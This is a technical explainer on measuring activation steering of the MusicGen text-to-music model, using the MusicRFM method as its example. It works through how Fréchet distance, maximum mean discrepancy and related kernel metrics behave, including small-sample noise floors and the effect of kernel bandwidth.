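# Measuring steered generation with Fréchet distance, maximum mean discrepancy, CLAP similarity and probe accuracy

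## Steering a music model and measuring the result

Activation steering changes what a trained generative model produces by altering the values it computes internally as it runs. The model's weights stay the same, and the user's prompt can too. Much of the early work was on language models, where steering can push text toward a tone, a topic or another language. Researchers have since applied steering to models that generate music from a written description. They often measure how well it worked with Fréchet distance (FD), maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), CLAP similarity and probe accuracy.

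The running example is MusicRFM, a steering method from *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* (Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2025), which was accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. The paper's tables list all four metrics at several steering strengths, so a reader can compare how the metrics change as the strength changes.

### How MusicGen turns a prompt into sound

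MusicRFM steers MusicGen, a text-to-music model that Copet, Kreuk and colleagues (2023) at Meta introduced in *Simple and Controllable Music Generation*. MusicGen works much like a language model, but it generates pieces of compressed audio instead of words. A separate network, EnCodec, compresses the audio into 50 frames a second and describes each frame with four tokens, each from a list of 2,048. The first token gives a coarse approximation of the frame, and each later token encodes the error remaining after the previous ones. Generating thirty seconds of music takes 1,500 steps.

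To generate a clip, MusicGen first converts the prompt into vectors with a text encoder called T5. Every layer of the model uses these vectors through cross-attention. At each step, the model computes probabilities for the next tokens from the prompt and the tokens generated so far, then draws at random from the 250 most likely. Finally, EnCodec converts the tokens into a waveform. Because of the random draw, the same prompt gives a different clip on every run, even without steering.

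The model computes activations between the incoming tokens and the outgoing probabilities. MusicGen-large, the version that Zhao and colleagues steer, has 48 layers, and at every step each layer outputs a list of 2,048 numbers called an activation vector. A 30-second clip therefore involves about 147 million of these numbers. Each layer adds its result to a running sum, called the residual stream, and passes that sum to the next layer.

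### Adding a direction

Suppose someone has found a direction q in this space, a list of 2,048 numbers with total length 1, such that activations lean along q when the music dwells on the note C♯. Steering adds a multiple of q while the model runs:

h′ = h + η0 · q

Here h is the activation vector at some layer and step, h′ is its replacement, and η0 is the steering strength. A strength of zero gives the unsteered output. A negative strength steers in the opposite direction, which is how MusicRFM makes music slower instead of faster. The addition affects all later layers because they work from the same running sum. It also affects later steps because the model takes its own earlier tokens as input.

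Many methods use this formula and differ mainly in where q comes from. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues, 2026) writes the strength as α. One of its methods takes the average activation under prompts that mention a concept and subtracts the average under prompts that mention its opposite. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many candidate features without labels. MusicRFM needs labels, which it gets from synthetic audio.

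### SynTheory and its seven categories

The labelled audio is SynTheory, a dataset that Wei, Freeman and colleagues (2024) built for *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?* The paper examines whether MusicGen and an older model, Jukebox, represent concepts from Western music theory internally. It uses probes, which are small classifiers or regressors trained to read an attribute from a model's activations. If a probe succeeds on clips outside its training set, the activations must contain information about the attribute.

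Wei and colleagues synthesised each clip to isolate one concept and hold the others constant. Each chord clip plays a single triad on each beat at 120 beats per minute (BPM). The tonal clips use 92 instruments so that a probe cannot rely on timbre, and the rhythmic clips use metronome-like percussion sounds.

| Category | Classes | SynTheory clips | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 12 pitch classes | 9,936 (88 of them silent) | 0.083 |
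| Intervals | 12, from minor second to octave | 39,744 | 0.083 |
| Scales | 7 modes | 15,456 | 0.143 |
| Chords | 4 (major, minor, diminished, augmented) | 13,248 | 0.25 |
| Chord progressions | 19 four-chord patterns | 20,976 | 0.053 |
| Time signatures | 8, from 2/2 to 12/8 | 1,200 | 0.125 |
| Tempo | none: a number from 50 to 210 BPM | 4,025 | not defined |

The chance level is one divided by the number of classes. One peer reviewer read most of MusicRFM's accuracies as below chance, and Zhao and colleagues replied that chance was not 50%. The chance level is also the expected accuracy if steering has no effect and each target has the same number of clips. With twelve target notes, clips aimed at C and clips aimed at C♯ would then come from the same distribution, and a probe would be expected to assign 1/12 of all clips to their intended notes, even if it assigned some notes more often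 than others.

### From a probe to a steering direction

Zhao and colleagues run each SynTheory clip through EnCodec and MusicGen-large and average each layer's activations over time, which gives one list of 2,048 numbers per layer for each clip. They then train a binary probe for every concept at every layer, for instance one that separates C♯ clips from clips of all other notes.

The probe is a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), a method from Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*. It alternates between fitting a predictor and working out which directions in the input affect that predictor most. The predictor in MusicRFM is kernel ridge regression, which scores a new clip by its weighted similarity to the training clips. Once it has a fitted predictor f, the algorithm computes at each training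 example the gradient gᵢ, meaning the direction in activation space along which f rises fastest, and forms the average gradient outer product (AGOP):

M = (1/n) Σ gᵢ gᵢᵀ

M is a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the eigenvalue of an eigenvector q is the average of (q · gᵢ)² over the examples. The top eigenvector is therefore the direction along which the predictor is most sensitive, averaged over the data. If each activation had only two numbers and two examples had gradients (2, 0) and (2, 1), the top eigenvector would be about (0.97, 0.26). It lies mostly along the first number, which affects the prediction in both examples.

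The algorithm then stretches the input along the sensitive directions and fits the predictor again. Zhao and colleagues run 15 such rounds, keep the one that does best on held-out clips, and steer with the top eigenvector alone. MusicRFM adapts a language-model method from *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025). Beaglehole and colleagues argue that this method is better than linear probes because it allows for concepts that may depend nonlinearly on activations, while the eigenvectors still supply directions to add to the activations.

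Squaring leaves the sign of the eigenvector undetermined, since q and −q are equally good. The sign matters because adding one of them should bring in C♯ and adding the other remove it. For language models, *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) sets the sign with a Pearson correlation.

MusicRFM also finds its directions under different conditions from those in which it uses them. It computes them from time-averaged activations on bare synthetic clips, then adds them step by step as the model generates music with drums, vocals and production. A direction that separates isolated notes is not guaranteed to move a full arrangement toward one of those notes, so the effect has to be measured.

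### Injecting it by layer and at random

Beaglehole and colleagues add their vectors at every layer and every position. On MusicGen, Zhao and colleagues found that this noticeably damaged the audio and weakened the match to the prompt, so they thinned it out. In MusicRFM the strength at layer ℓ and step t is a product:

η(ℓ, t) = η0 · w(ℓ) · φ(t) · gate(t)

The weight w(ℓ) depends on how well the probe at layer ℓ performed. Zhao and colleagues rescale the layers' scores to run from 0 to 1 and raise them to the power 1/0.95. They call the scheme exponential, but at this setting it is close to linear, and a layer halfway up the scale gets a weight of 0.48. The schedule φ(t) lets a user fade an attribute in or out, and Zhao and colleagues test this separately. The gate lets the push through at random, with probability p = 0.3.

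The paper describes the coin toss in two ways. In the ablations, one toss at each step decides whether to steer all the layers or none, so a 1,500-step clip is steered on about 450 steps. In the pseudocode, each layer gets its own toss, which would steer some of the layers on nearly every step. Both versions apply the same amount of steering on average, but they could produce different music.

In both versions, setting η0 to 0.60 gives the best layer an average push of 0.18 and the other layers less. The value 0.60 is therefore meaningful only for this model, with these weights and this gate.

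### The evaluation

Zhao and colleagues take their prompts from *The Song Describer Dataset* (Manco, Weck and colleagues, 2023), which contains about 1,100 human-written descriptions of 706 recordings. They use a fixed set of 250 prompts for each category and generate 250 clips for every class at each of four strengths (0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60). That makes 3,000 clips per strength for notes alone. Tempo has no classes, so they steer it in both directions and average the results for each positive strength and its negative.

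Zhao and colleagues compare three conditions: steering alone, writing the request into the prompt (such as "Note: C♯") without steering, and both together. Both distances are measured against the clips that unsteered MusicGen-large produces from the original prompts. When a reviewer asked which steering strength is best, Zhao and colleagues answered that the user should set η0 according to how much fidelity to the prompt they will give up for control.

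### Four numbers and what they are for

Three of the four metrics need an encoder, a fixed network that turns an audio clip into a list of numbers called its embedding. A good encoder places clips that sound alike close together, so the distance between embeddings indicates how similar the clips sound. Embeddings are usually activations from near the encoder's output. The encoder is separate from MusicGen, and steering does not change it. The fourth metric, probe accuracy, instead uses a probe on the activations of MusicGen itself.

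FD measures how far the average and spread of the steered clips' embeddings have moved from those of the unsteered clips. MMD compares the two sets of embeddings point by point, so it can also detect differences in shape that the average and spread miss. CLAP similarity uses a model trained on pairs of audio and captions to measure how well a clip still fits its text prompt. Probe accuracy is how often a classifier finds the intended attribute in the output. When a reviewer called FD and MMD together "a bit redundant", Zhao and colleagues replied that the two have been seen to capture different things.

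The four metrics measure different things. Probe accuracy measures control, or whether the attribute appeared. FD and MMD, with unsteered outputs as the reference, measure how much of the original is preserved. CLAP similarity to the prompt measures prompt adherence. None of the four directly measures whether the result is good to listen to.

When the reference is the model's own unsteered output, a low FD or MMD means only that steering has changed little. The distances are easily mistaken for measures of quality, partly because they are used that way elsewhere. Copet and colleagues, for example, compute FD against a benchmark of music clips and take a low value as a sign that the generated audio is plausible. One of MusicRFM's reviewers said the rise in FD and MMD was their biggest concern with the paper, because it seemed to imply worse music. The rise may well accompany worse music, but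 a well-played piece in a new key would also raise the distances. In their own benchmark, Staniszewski and colleagues measure preservation, the target concept and audio quality separately, using a set of automatic aesthetic scores for quality.

They also write that no single metric is adequate for judging a steering method. A strength of zero preserves the original output perfectly but gives no control, while a model that only droned a C♯ could score very well on note accuracy and badly on everything else. Between these extremes, an ablation of the gate in MusicRFM shows that choosing by accuracy alone would favor a version that had largely lost the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues steered every layer at every step, the classifier found the intended attribute in 96% of the clips, but FD was 0.599 and CLAP similarity was 0.155, against 0.332 for unsteered MusicGen. With the gate at 0.3, accuracy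 fell to 70%, but FD dropped to 0.118 and CLAP similarity recovered to 0.306.

Some of the change is intended. Staniszewski and colleagues give the example of tempo, since a song cannot speed up without altering its structure. A distance from the unsteered output includes both this alteration and any damage, so we cannot tell from the distance alone how much of the change is damage.

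## Fréchet distance between steered and unsteered outputs

Fréchet distance (FD), usually called Fréchet audio distance (FAD) for audio, compares two sets of clips by the mean and covariance of their embeddings. *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025) describes metrics of this family as a choice of reference set, audio representation, and divergence, the formula for comparing the two sets.

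Dowson and Landau published the formula for the Fréchet distance between Gaussian distributions, which are fully described by a mean and a covariance, in 1982. In 2017 Heusel and colleagues applied it to embeddings of generated images from the Inception image classifier and called the result the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). Kilgour and colleagues adapted FID to audio in 2019 to evaluate music-enhancement algorithms. The audio version then became the default metric for generated music. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) gives three reasons: it takes little compute, it needs no matching recording for each generated clip, and in the original tests it tracked listeners' ratings of distorted music better than older signal-based measures did.

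In steering experiments, every steered clip has an unsteered counterpart from the same prompt, but FD does not use this pairing. If steering made the model produce techno for the jazz prompts and jazz for the techno prompts, the two sets could still be similar overall, and FD could stay near zero.

### From clips to a number

The calculation has four steps:

1. Generate steered and unsteered clips from the same prompts.
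2. Run every clip through the encoder to get its embeddings.
3. Compute the mean and covariance of the embeddings in each set.
4. Put the two means and two covariances into the formula below.

Most encoders work on short windows, so the second step gives several embeddings per clip. A researcher can keep them all or average them into one, and the results differ because averaging removes the variation within a clip. Among the encoders that Gui, Gamper and colleagues (2023) tested in *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation*, VGGish, an audio classifier, returns 128 numbers for every 0.96 seconds. LAION-CLAP, a version of CLAP, returns 512 numbers for each 10-second window, and the windows start one second apart. A 30-second clip therefore gives 31 VGGish embeddings or 21 LAION-CLAP embeddings.

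With subscript s for steered and u for unsteered, the formula is

FD = ‖μs − μu‖² + tr(Σs + Σu − 2(ΣsΣu)^½)

Here μ is the average of a set's embeddings and Σ is their covariance matrix. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of each number in the embedding, and the other entries measure how each pair of numbers varies together. The exponent ½ means a matrix square root, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

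The first term of the formula is the squared distance between the two averages, which grows when steering pushes the clips in a common direction. The trace term is zero when the two covariances are equal, and it grows when steering changes how much the clips vary or in what ways.

In one dimension, the formula reduces to (μs − μu)² + (σs − σu)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose an encoder returns one number per clip, and these numbers are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the unsteered clips, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8 for the steered clips. The means contribute 0.5² = 0.25 and the standard deviations contribute (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, so FD is 0.29.

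This number has a concrete meaning. One way to turn the first bell curve into the second is to move each point x to 0.8x + 0.5. The average squared length of those moves is 0.29, and no other way of moving the points has a lower average. Because FD is in squared units, a shift twice as large makes the first term four times as large. (Some authors reserve the name for the square root, which would be 0.54 here.)

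With more than one dimension, FD can also rise when every mean and variance stays the same. Suppose an embedding has two dimensions, each with variance 1. They are uncorrelated in the unsteered clips, but steering gives them a correlation of 0.8. FD is then about 0.42, all of it from the trace term.

### What the mean and covariance leave out

The formula gives the distance between two Gaussians, but music embeddings need not be Gaussian. Suppose the unsteered clips again follow N(0, 1), and steering puts half of the clips at exactly +1 and the other half at −1. Both sets have mean 0 and variance 1, so FD is 0, even though turning one distribution into the other would require moving points by an average squared distance of about 0.40. MMD can tell these two sets apart.

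Pooling clips steered toward different targets can have a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues told a reviewer that for tempo they "combine the generations" from positive and negative strengths. If they pool the clips before computing FD, much of the change could cancel. In one dimension, suppose that faster clips follow N(0.5, 1) and slower clips follow N(−0.5, 1). Each group alone has an FD of 0.25 from the unsteered N(0, 1), so averaging the two distances gives 0.25. The pooled set has mean 0 and variance 1.25, and its FD is only 0.014. The same choice between pooling and averaging arises for the twelve note targets.

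A single FD also cannot show whether all the clips changed slightly or a few broke completely. Gui and colleagues suggest computing FD separately for each song, from the embeddings of its windows, to find outliers. In their test on MusicCaps, a set of 10-second YouTube excerpts, the excerpts that scored highest with one encoder had heavy distortion or clipping. Researchers studying steering could rank their clips the same way and listen to those with the highest scores.

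### Why few clips give a high score

So far the means and covariances have been exact. In practice a researcher estimates them from a limited number of clips, which generally makes the FD too high. Modrzejewski and colleagues point out that the estimated covariances are unbiased, meaning correct on average. The bias arises because the distance is a nonlinear function of the estimates.

Sampling error makes the Fréchet distance (FD) between two samples positive on average, even when both come from the same distribution. If we draw two sets of 250 numbers from N(0, 1), the difference between their means is zero on average, but its square averages 2/250 = 0.008. The squared difference between their standard deviations adds about 0.004 for the same reason. The expected FD is therefore about 0.012, although the true distance is zero. The value that a distance takes between two samples from the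 same distribution is called its noise floor.

The problem is much worse in 512 dimensions, because the covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries to estimate. If each clip contributes one embedding, 250 clips provide only 128,000 numbers. Once the mean is subtracted, 250 points can vary in at most 249 directions, so the estimated covariance has zero variance in at least 263 of the 512 directions. A second sample from the same model would have zero variance in a different set of directions, and this mismatch would increase FD even though the model had not changed.

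In an idealised case where the 512 numbers are independent and have equal variance, two sets of 250 independent clips drawn from the same distribution have an expected FD of more than 60% of the total variance (the sum of the 512 variances). When the clips greatly outnumber the dimensions, this floor is roughly (d + 5)/(2n) of the total variance, for d dimensions and n clips in each set. Reducing it to 1% would take about 26,000 clips per set.

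Real embeddings have a lower floor than this because most of their variance lies in fewer directions. Keeping every window also lowers the floor, since 250 clips of 30 seconds give 5,250 LAION-CLAP embeddings. But overlapping windows from the same clip are similar, so these embeddings provide far less information than 5,250 independent observations would.

Retkowski, Stępniak and Modrzejewski (2024) measured such floors in *Frechet Music Distance*, which applies the same formula to symbolic music (files of notes instead of sound). They compared whole datasets with random samples drawn from them, including MAESTRO (virtuoso piano performances) and MidiCaps (a large, varied collection).

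| Reference set | Pieces in the random sample | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO (1,276 pieces) | 1,000 | 0.28 |
| MAESTRO | 500 | 1.62 |
| MAESTRO | 100 | 11.14 |
| MidiCaps (168,385 pieces) | 10,000 | 1.15 |
| MidiCaps | 1,000 | 12.15 |

These values come from a different encoder, so they cannot be compared with MusicRFM's. Still, for MidiCaps, a sample one tenth the size gave a distance about ten times as large, consistent with the 1/n rule. The floor also depends on the music. At 1,000 pieces, it was 0.28 for MAESTRO and 12.15 for MidiCaps. Part of this gap arises because MidiCaps is more varied. The rest is an artefact, because a sample of 1,000 MAESTRO pieces contains most of the dataset it is compared with.

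The floor, which is the Fréchet distance measured for unaltered music, can be larger than the distance caused by a real musical change. When Retkowski and colleagues added random pitch errors to about a tenth of the notes in MAESTRO, the distance from the original was 4.86. The distance for a sample of 100 unaltered pieces was more than twice as large.

They also tried other ways of estimating the mean and covariance, including shrinkage, which pulls a noisy covariance matrix toward a simpler one. All the methods tended to overestimate the distance for small samples, though basic shrinkage came closest to the correct value.

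### Extrapolating to an infinite sample

Gui and colleagues found that the bias varies between models. In their plots, FD falls as the number of embeddings grows, at rates that depend on the music generator (AudioLDM or Mubert, for example) and the encoder (such as MERT or EnCodec). The ranking of two models could therefore change with the sample size. Gui and colleagues add that the papers introducing MusicLM, Noise2Music and MusicGen typically do not disclose the sample size or the evaluation data.

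Gui and colleagues' remedy is FAD∞, which follows a method Chong and Forsyth developed for images. They draw random samples of several sizes N from the test set's embeddings, compute FD for each, and fit a straight line to the scores as a function of 1/N. The line's value at 1/N = 0 estimates the score for an infinite sample. They report that straight lines fit reasonably well for a range of test sets and encoders.

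The MidiCaps figures above can be used to check this extrapolation, because the true distance there is zero. A straight line in 1/N through 12.15 at N = 1,000 and 1.15 at N = 10,000 reaches −0.07 at infinite N, which is much closer to zero than either measurement.

The procedure would be of limited help to a steering study because it resamples only the test set, so any error from a small reference set remains. This error should be small for the reference sets Gui and colleagues used, such as FMA-Pop, which has 4,230 songs. A study with a few hundred unsteered clips would need to extrapolate over both sets together.

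The other limitation is that Gui and colleagues sample with replacement, so the same embedding can appear many times in one draw. As the sample size grows, the draw's distribution approaches that of the test set, so the extrapolated FD should be roughly the ordinary FD of the full test set, including the bias from its limited size. Sampling without replacement avoids this because each smaller sample behaves like a fresh set of clips from the model. Even so, 250 clips leave a short range of sizes from which to extrapolate.

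### The noise floor in MusicRFM

At η0 = 0.15, Zhao and colleagues' weakest setting, FD with steering alone is 0.110 for intervals, 0.113 for notes, 0.114 for scales, 0.116 for chords and 0.122 for tempo. It is higher for chord progressions (0.131) and time signatures (0.162). They don't report FD for η0 = 0, so it is unclear how much of the roughly 0.11 comes from steering and how much would appear between two batches of unsteered clips.

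Several results suggest that most of the measured FD is noise. As the strength rises from 0.15 to 0.60, FD for chords goes from 0.116 to 0.114, 0.110 and 0.119, and FD for scales stays between 0.114 and 0.119. Probe accuracy for chords rises from 27% to 34% over the same range, so steering does appear to have an effect. In the ablations, the lowest FD values are 0.108, when the gate opens on 15% of steps, and 0.109, when only four layers are steered. Extrapolating from the other categories gives similar values. If FD were a constant plus a term proportional to η0², the results at the weakest and strongest settings would put the constant at 0.109 for notes and 0.102 for intervals.

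Other rows of the same table point to a lower floor. When Zhao and colleagues wrote the target into the prompt and did not steer, FD was 0.069 for chords and 0.082 for intervals. Adding steering at η0 = 0.30 to the chord prompts gave 0.071, well below the 0.114 for steering alone at that strength. If all these conditions used the same number of clips and the same processing, the floor for chords could hardly be much above 0.07, and around 0.04 of the weakest steering result would be real change. But Zhao and colleagues ran the prompt conditions later, in response to reviewers, so a difference in clip count or pooling could also explain the gap.

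Three details of the implementation would help to settle this:

- **The encoder.** Zhao and colleagues name the checkpoint they use for CLAP similarity but no encoder for FD. They cite Gui and colleagues for the metric, who tested encoders with anywhere from 128 to 1,024 dimensions. The floor depends heavily on that number, and the scale of FD depends on the encoder as well.
- **The pooling.** Computing FD class by class and averaging the results keeps the small-sample bias of 250 clips. Pooling all twelve notes gives 3,000 steered clips and a lower floor, but shifts toward different notes can partly cancel. Pooling also does nothing to enlarge the unsteered set, which may contain only one clip for each of the 250 prompts.
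- **The random seeds.** If the steered and unsteered runs start from the same seed and make the same random draws, then η0 = 0 reproduces every clip exactly and FD is 0. With independent seeds, even η0 = 0 gives a positive FD.

One could measure the floor directly with the released code by generating a second unsteered set from the same 250 prompts with new seeds, then comparing it with the first using the same encoder, pooling and number of clips. Reusing the prompts should give a lower floor than unrelated sets would, because both sets then share the variety that comes from the prompts. Repeating this several times would show how much FD varies by chance, and whether a change from 0.110 to 0.119 is larger than that variation.

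Until someone measures the floor, comparisons within a category are safer than comparisons between experiments of different sizes. When Zhao and colleagues steered two attributes at once, they generated 100 clips per configuration instead of 250 per class. FD for notes at η0 = 0.30 was 0.566, compared with 0.130 for notes alone. They attribute the rise to greater drift from the unsteered music, and the fall in CLAP similarity from 0.311 to 0.205 supports this explanation. But smaller samples also raise FD, so part of the increase may come from the sample size.

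## Maximum mean discrepancy and how it differs from Fréchet distance

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of clips by scoring the similarity of pairs of embeddings, whereas Fréchet distance first reduces each set to a mean and a covariance. MMD is large when two clips from the same set tend to be more similar than two clips from different sets. Statisticians developed it to test whether two samples come from the same distribution, and researchers now also report it as a distance.

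### Three averages of pairwise similarity

The function that scores a pair is the kernel, k(x, y). The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The Gaussian kernel equals 1 when two embeddings are identical and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. Two embeddings a distance σ apart have a similarity of 0.61, and two embeddings 3σ apart have a similarity of 0.01.

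The squared MMD combines three expected values:

MMD² = E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(u, u′)] − 2E[k(s, u)]

Here s and s′ are independent steered clips, and u and u′ are independent unsteered clips. The first two terms are the average similarities within each set, and the third is the average similarity between the sets. If the two distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and MMD² is zero. Papers usually report MMD² but call it MMD.

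In the earlier example, the unsteered clips follow N(0, 1) and steering puts half of the clips at +1 and half at −1. FD is 0 because the means and variances match. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, two unsteered clips have an average similarity of 1/√3, or 0.5774. Two steered clips land on the same point half the time, with similarity 1, and on opposite points half the time, with similarity e⁻² = 0.1353, so their average similarity is 0.5677. The average similarity between a steered and an unsteered clip is 0.5507. MMD² is therefore 0.5774 + 0.5677 − 2 × 0.5507, or about 0.044.

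For comparison, shifting the distribution from N(0, 1) to N(0.5, 1) gives an MMD² of 0.047 with the same kernel. MMD² is nearly the same for both changes, while FD is 0 for the earlier change and 0.25 for this shift.

In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) ran a two-dimensional version of this experiment. They split a Gaussian into four clusters and moved them apart, shrinking each one to keep the overall mean and covariance fixed. FD and its extrapolated version stayed at zero throughout, while MMD rose at every step.

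The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, which means that MMD² is zero only if the two distributions are identical. This guarantee applies to the exact distributions, but a researcher with a few hundred clips can only estimate MMD².

### Why the estimate can be negative

With n steered and m unsteered clips, the usual estimate replaces each expectation with an average over pairs:

(1/(n(n−1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(sᵢ, sⱼ) + (1/(m(m−1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(uᵢ, uⱼ) − (2/(nm)) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(sᵢ, uⱼ)

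The first two sums leave out each clip's pairing with itself. These pairs always have a similarity of 1, so including them would make each set look more tightly grouped than it is and raise the estimate. Leaving them out makes the estimate unbiased, whereas FD is too high on average in small samples.

An unbiased estimate of MMD² can be negative, even though the true value cannot. If the two distributions are identical, the true value is zero, so estimates that vary between samples must sometimes fall below zero to average zero.

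With the simplest kernel, k(x, y) = x · y, and n clips in each set, the estimate is the squared difference between the two sample means minus 1/n times the sum of the two sample variances. In the earlier example of two batches of 250 numbers from N(0, 1), the squared difference between the sample means averages 2/250 = 0.008 from chance alone, and the estimator subtracts about 0.008 to compensate. If the two sample means are equal, the estimate is about −0.008.

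A slightly negative MMD is therefore normal when steering has had no detectable effect. Removing the bias centres the estimates on zero when steering has no effect, but they still vary from sample to sample, and a researcher needs repeated unsteered batches to measure that variation.

### KID, CMMD and KAD

Three named metrics are versions of MMD with a fixed kernel.

| Metric | Kernel | Bandwidth | Introduced for |
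|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel Inception Distance (KID), 2018 | cubic polynomial, (1 + x · y/d)³ | none | images |
| CMMD, 2024 | Gaussian | σ = 10 | images |
| Kernel Audio Distance (KAD), 2025 | Gaussian | σ = median distance between pairs | audio |

KID's kernel divides the dot product of two embeddings by their number of dimensions d, adds 1 and cubes the result. With this kernel, KID compares only the two distributions' means, second moments and third moments. All three match in the two-point example, so KID, like FD, would be exactly 0. Jayasumana and colleagues give this limit as their reason for choosing a Gaussian kernel for CMMD. They apply it to embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, and multiply the result by 1,000 to make it easier to read.

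KAD, introduced by Chung and colleagues in 2025, sets its bandwidth σ with the median heuristic, which uses the median distance between pairs of embeddings. Papers differ on which pairs to use. *SsgCaps* (2026), a paper on generated sound scenes, takes the median within the reference set. Jeong (2026), in *Optimal Transport Audio Distance with Learned Riemannian Ground Metrics*, could not at first reproduce KAD's published results, and traced part of the gap to having computed the median over both sets pooled together. Jeong concludes that the original uses the evaluated set only. In a steering study, the evaluated set is the steered clips, so σ would then change with the steering strength η0, and scores at different strengths would come from different kernels. Computing σ once from the unsteered clips and using it at every strength avoids this.

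Papers also use the names loosely. *DrumGAN* (2020), a paper on generating drum sounds, reports a "KID" whose kernel, 1/(1 + ‖x − y‖²/16), is neither cubic nor Gaussian. To interpret a published MMD, a reader needs the kernel, the bandwidth, any scale factor and the encoder.

### A wide bandwidth leaves only the means

The bandwidth determines which differences a Gaussian kernel registers. When σ is much larger than the distances between embeddings, the kernel is close to a straight line in the squared distance:

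k(x, y) ≈ 1 − ‖x − y‖² / 2σ²

Putting this into the formula for MMD² removes most of it. The ones cancel, since 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The average squared distance between two steered clips is 2 tr Σs, and between two unsteered clips it is 2 tr Σu. Between a steered and an unsteered clip it is ‖μs − μu‖² + tr Σs + tr Σu. The variances cancel too, which leaves

MMD² ≈ ‖μs − μu‖² / σ²

This is the first term of FD divided by the squared bandwidth. Differences in covariance appear only in the next term of the expansion, which has σ⁴ in the denominator.

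The one-dimensional examples show how strong the effect is. At bandwidth 1, the half-unit shift and the split into two points had almost the same MMD², 0.047 and 0.044. At bandwidth 10, the shift gives 0.0024, close to the approximation's 0.0025, while the split gives about 0.000000007. The theory guarantees that the split's value is positive, but no realistic number of clips could distinguish it from zero.

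CMMD's bandwidth is wide in this sense. Jayasumana and colleagues scale CLIP embeddings to length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart, and with σ = 10 every pair has a similarity between 0.980 and 1. In the *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (2024), they defend the Gaussian kernel as an infinite series of polynomial kernels that captures differences of every order. But they write out the series for a much narrower kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²), whose first-order and second-order terms have equal weight. At σ = 10, the second-order term has 1/200 of the weight of the first. The wide bandwidth may also be why they found that changing σ had little effect on the metric's overall trends, since changing an already wide σ multiplies every score by nearly the same factor.

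### Which changes the default kernels detect

A bandwidth equal to the median distance gives a typical pair a similarity of about 0.61, so it is narrower than CMMD's. How much an MMD with this bandwidth detects beyond a difference in means has to be measured on real embeddings. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026) measured this for the kernels of KID and KAD in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*.

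They used five sets of embeddings. One came from CLaMP 2, an encoder for notated music, applied to 23,636 folk tunes. Two came from the audio encoders VGGish and PANNs, applied to 1,999 clips in eight genres. The other two were Inception embeddings of the image collections CIFAR-10 and STL-10. In each run they drew two separate samples of 780 from the same collection and altered one of them:

- **Mean shift.** Every point moves by the same amount in a random direction. The amount is a tenth of the typical distance from a point to the mean.
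- **Contraction.** Every point moves 10% of the way toward the mean.
- **Rotation.** The whole cloud turns about its mean. The mean and the total variance stay the same, but the directions in which the embeddings vary most are different.

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski matched the strengths using the square root of the FD formula. By that measure, the contraction is exactly as large as the mean shift and the rotation is at least as large. They then ran MMD as a permutation test. The test pools the two samples, reassigns the points to two groups at random 500 times, and recomputes MMD each time. They counted the change as detected if the real MMD was larger than about 95% of the shuffled ones.

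The table gives the number of detections in 20 runs for the music and audio embeddings, as a range where the three encoders differ.

| Change | KAD's kernel (median bandwidth) | KID's kernel (cubic) | Narrow Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Contraction | 20 | 0–3 | 20 (PANNs) |
| Rotation | 1–4 | 0–2 | 20 |

Both default kernels detected the mean shift every time and almost always missed the rotation. Results on the image embeddings were similar, with the rotation detected in 2 or 3 of 20 runs. The pattern was the same when the rotation exactly matched the shift in distance instead of being slightly larger. In the units that papers report, the rotation moved KID and KAD by less than one standard deviation of the noise floor, while the mean shift moved them by 9 to 29 standard deviations.

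KAD's kernel detected contraction in every run with all five sets of embeddings, while the cubic kernel detected it in at most 6 of 20 runs with any set. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) also found that KID detects changes in spread poorly on image embeddings.

The next term of the wide-bandwidth expansion helps to explain why KAD's kernel handles contraction so much better than rotation. For two Gaussians with the same mean, that term is

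((tr Σs − tr Σu)² + 2‖Σs − Σu‖²) / 4σ⁴

where ‖Σs − Σu‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two covariance matrices. A contraction lowers the variance in every dimension at once. These reductions add up in the first part before it is squared, so they produce a large value. A rotation keeps the total variance, so the first part is zero and only the second remains.

KID's weakness has a different source, because its formula does include a comparison of second moments:

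KID = (3/d)‖Δμ‖² + (3/d²)‖ΔM₂‖² + (1/d³)‖ΔM₃‖²

Δμ is the difference between the means, and ΔM₂ and ΔM₃ are the differences between the second and third moments. A difference in covariance would always give a positive KID with unlimited samples, but with 780 samples the random variation of the whole statistic hides that effect.

A narrower bandwidth restored most of the lost sensitivity for music and audio. When Radzikowski and Modrzejewski set σ² to between 0.05 and 0.1 times the median squared distance, the Gaussian kernel detected the rotation in 18 to 20 of 20 runs. But at 0.01 times that distance, the kernel missed even the mean shift in at least 16 of 20 runs, presumably because almost every pair of clips then has a similarity near zero. On the image embeddings, the best Gaussian bandwidth detected the rotation only about half the time, and a kernel based on the sum of absolute differences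 worked better.

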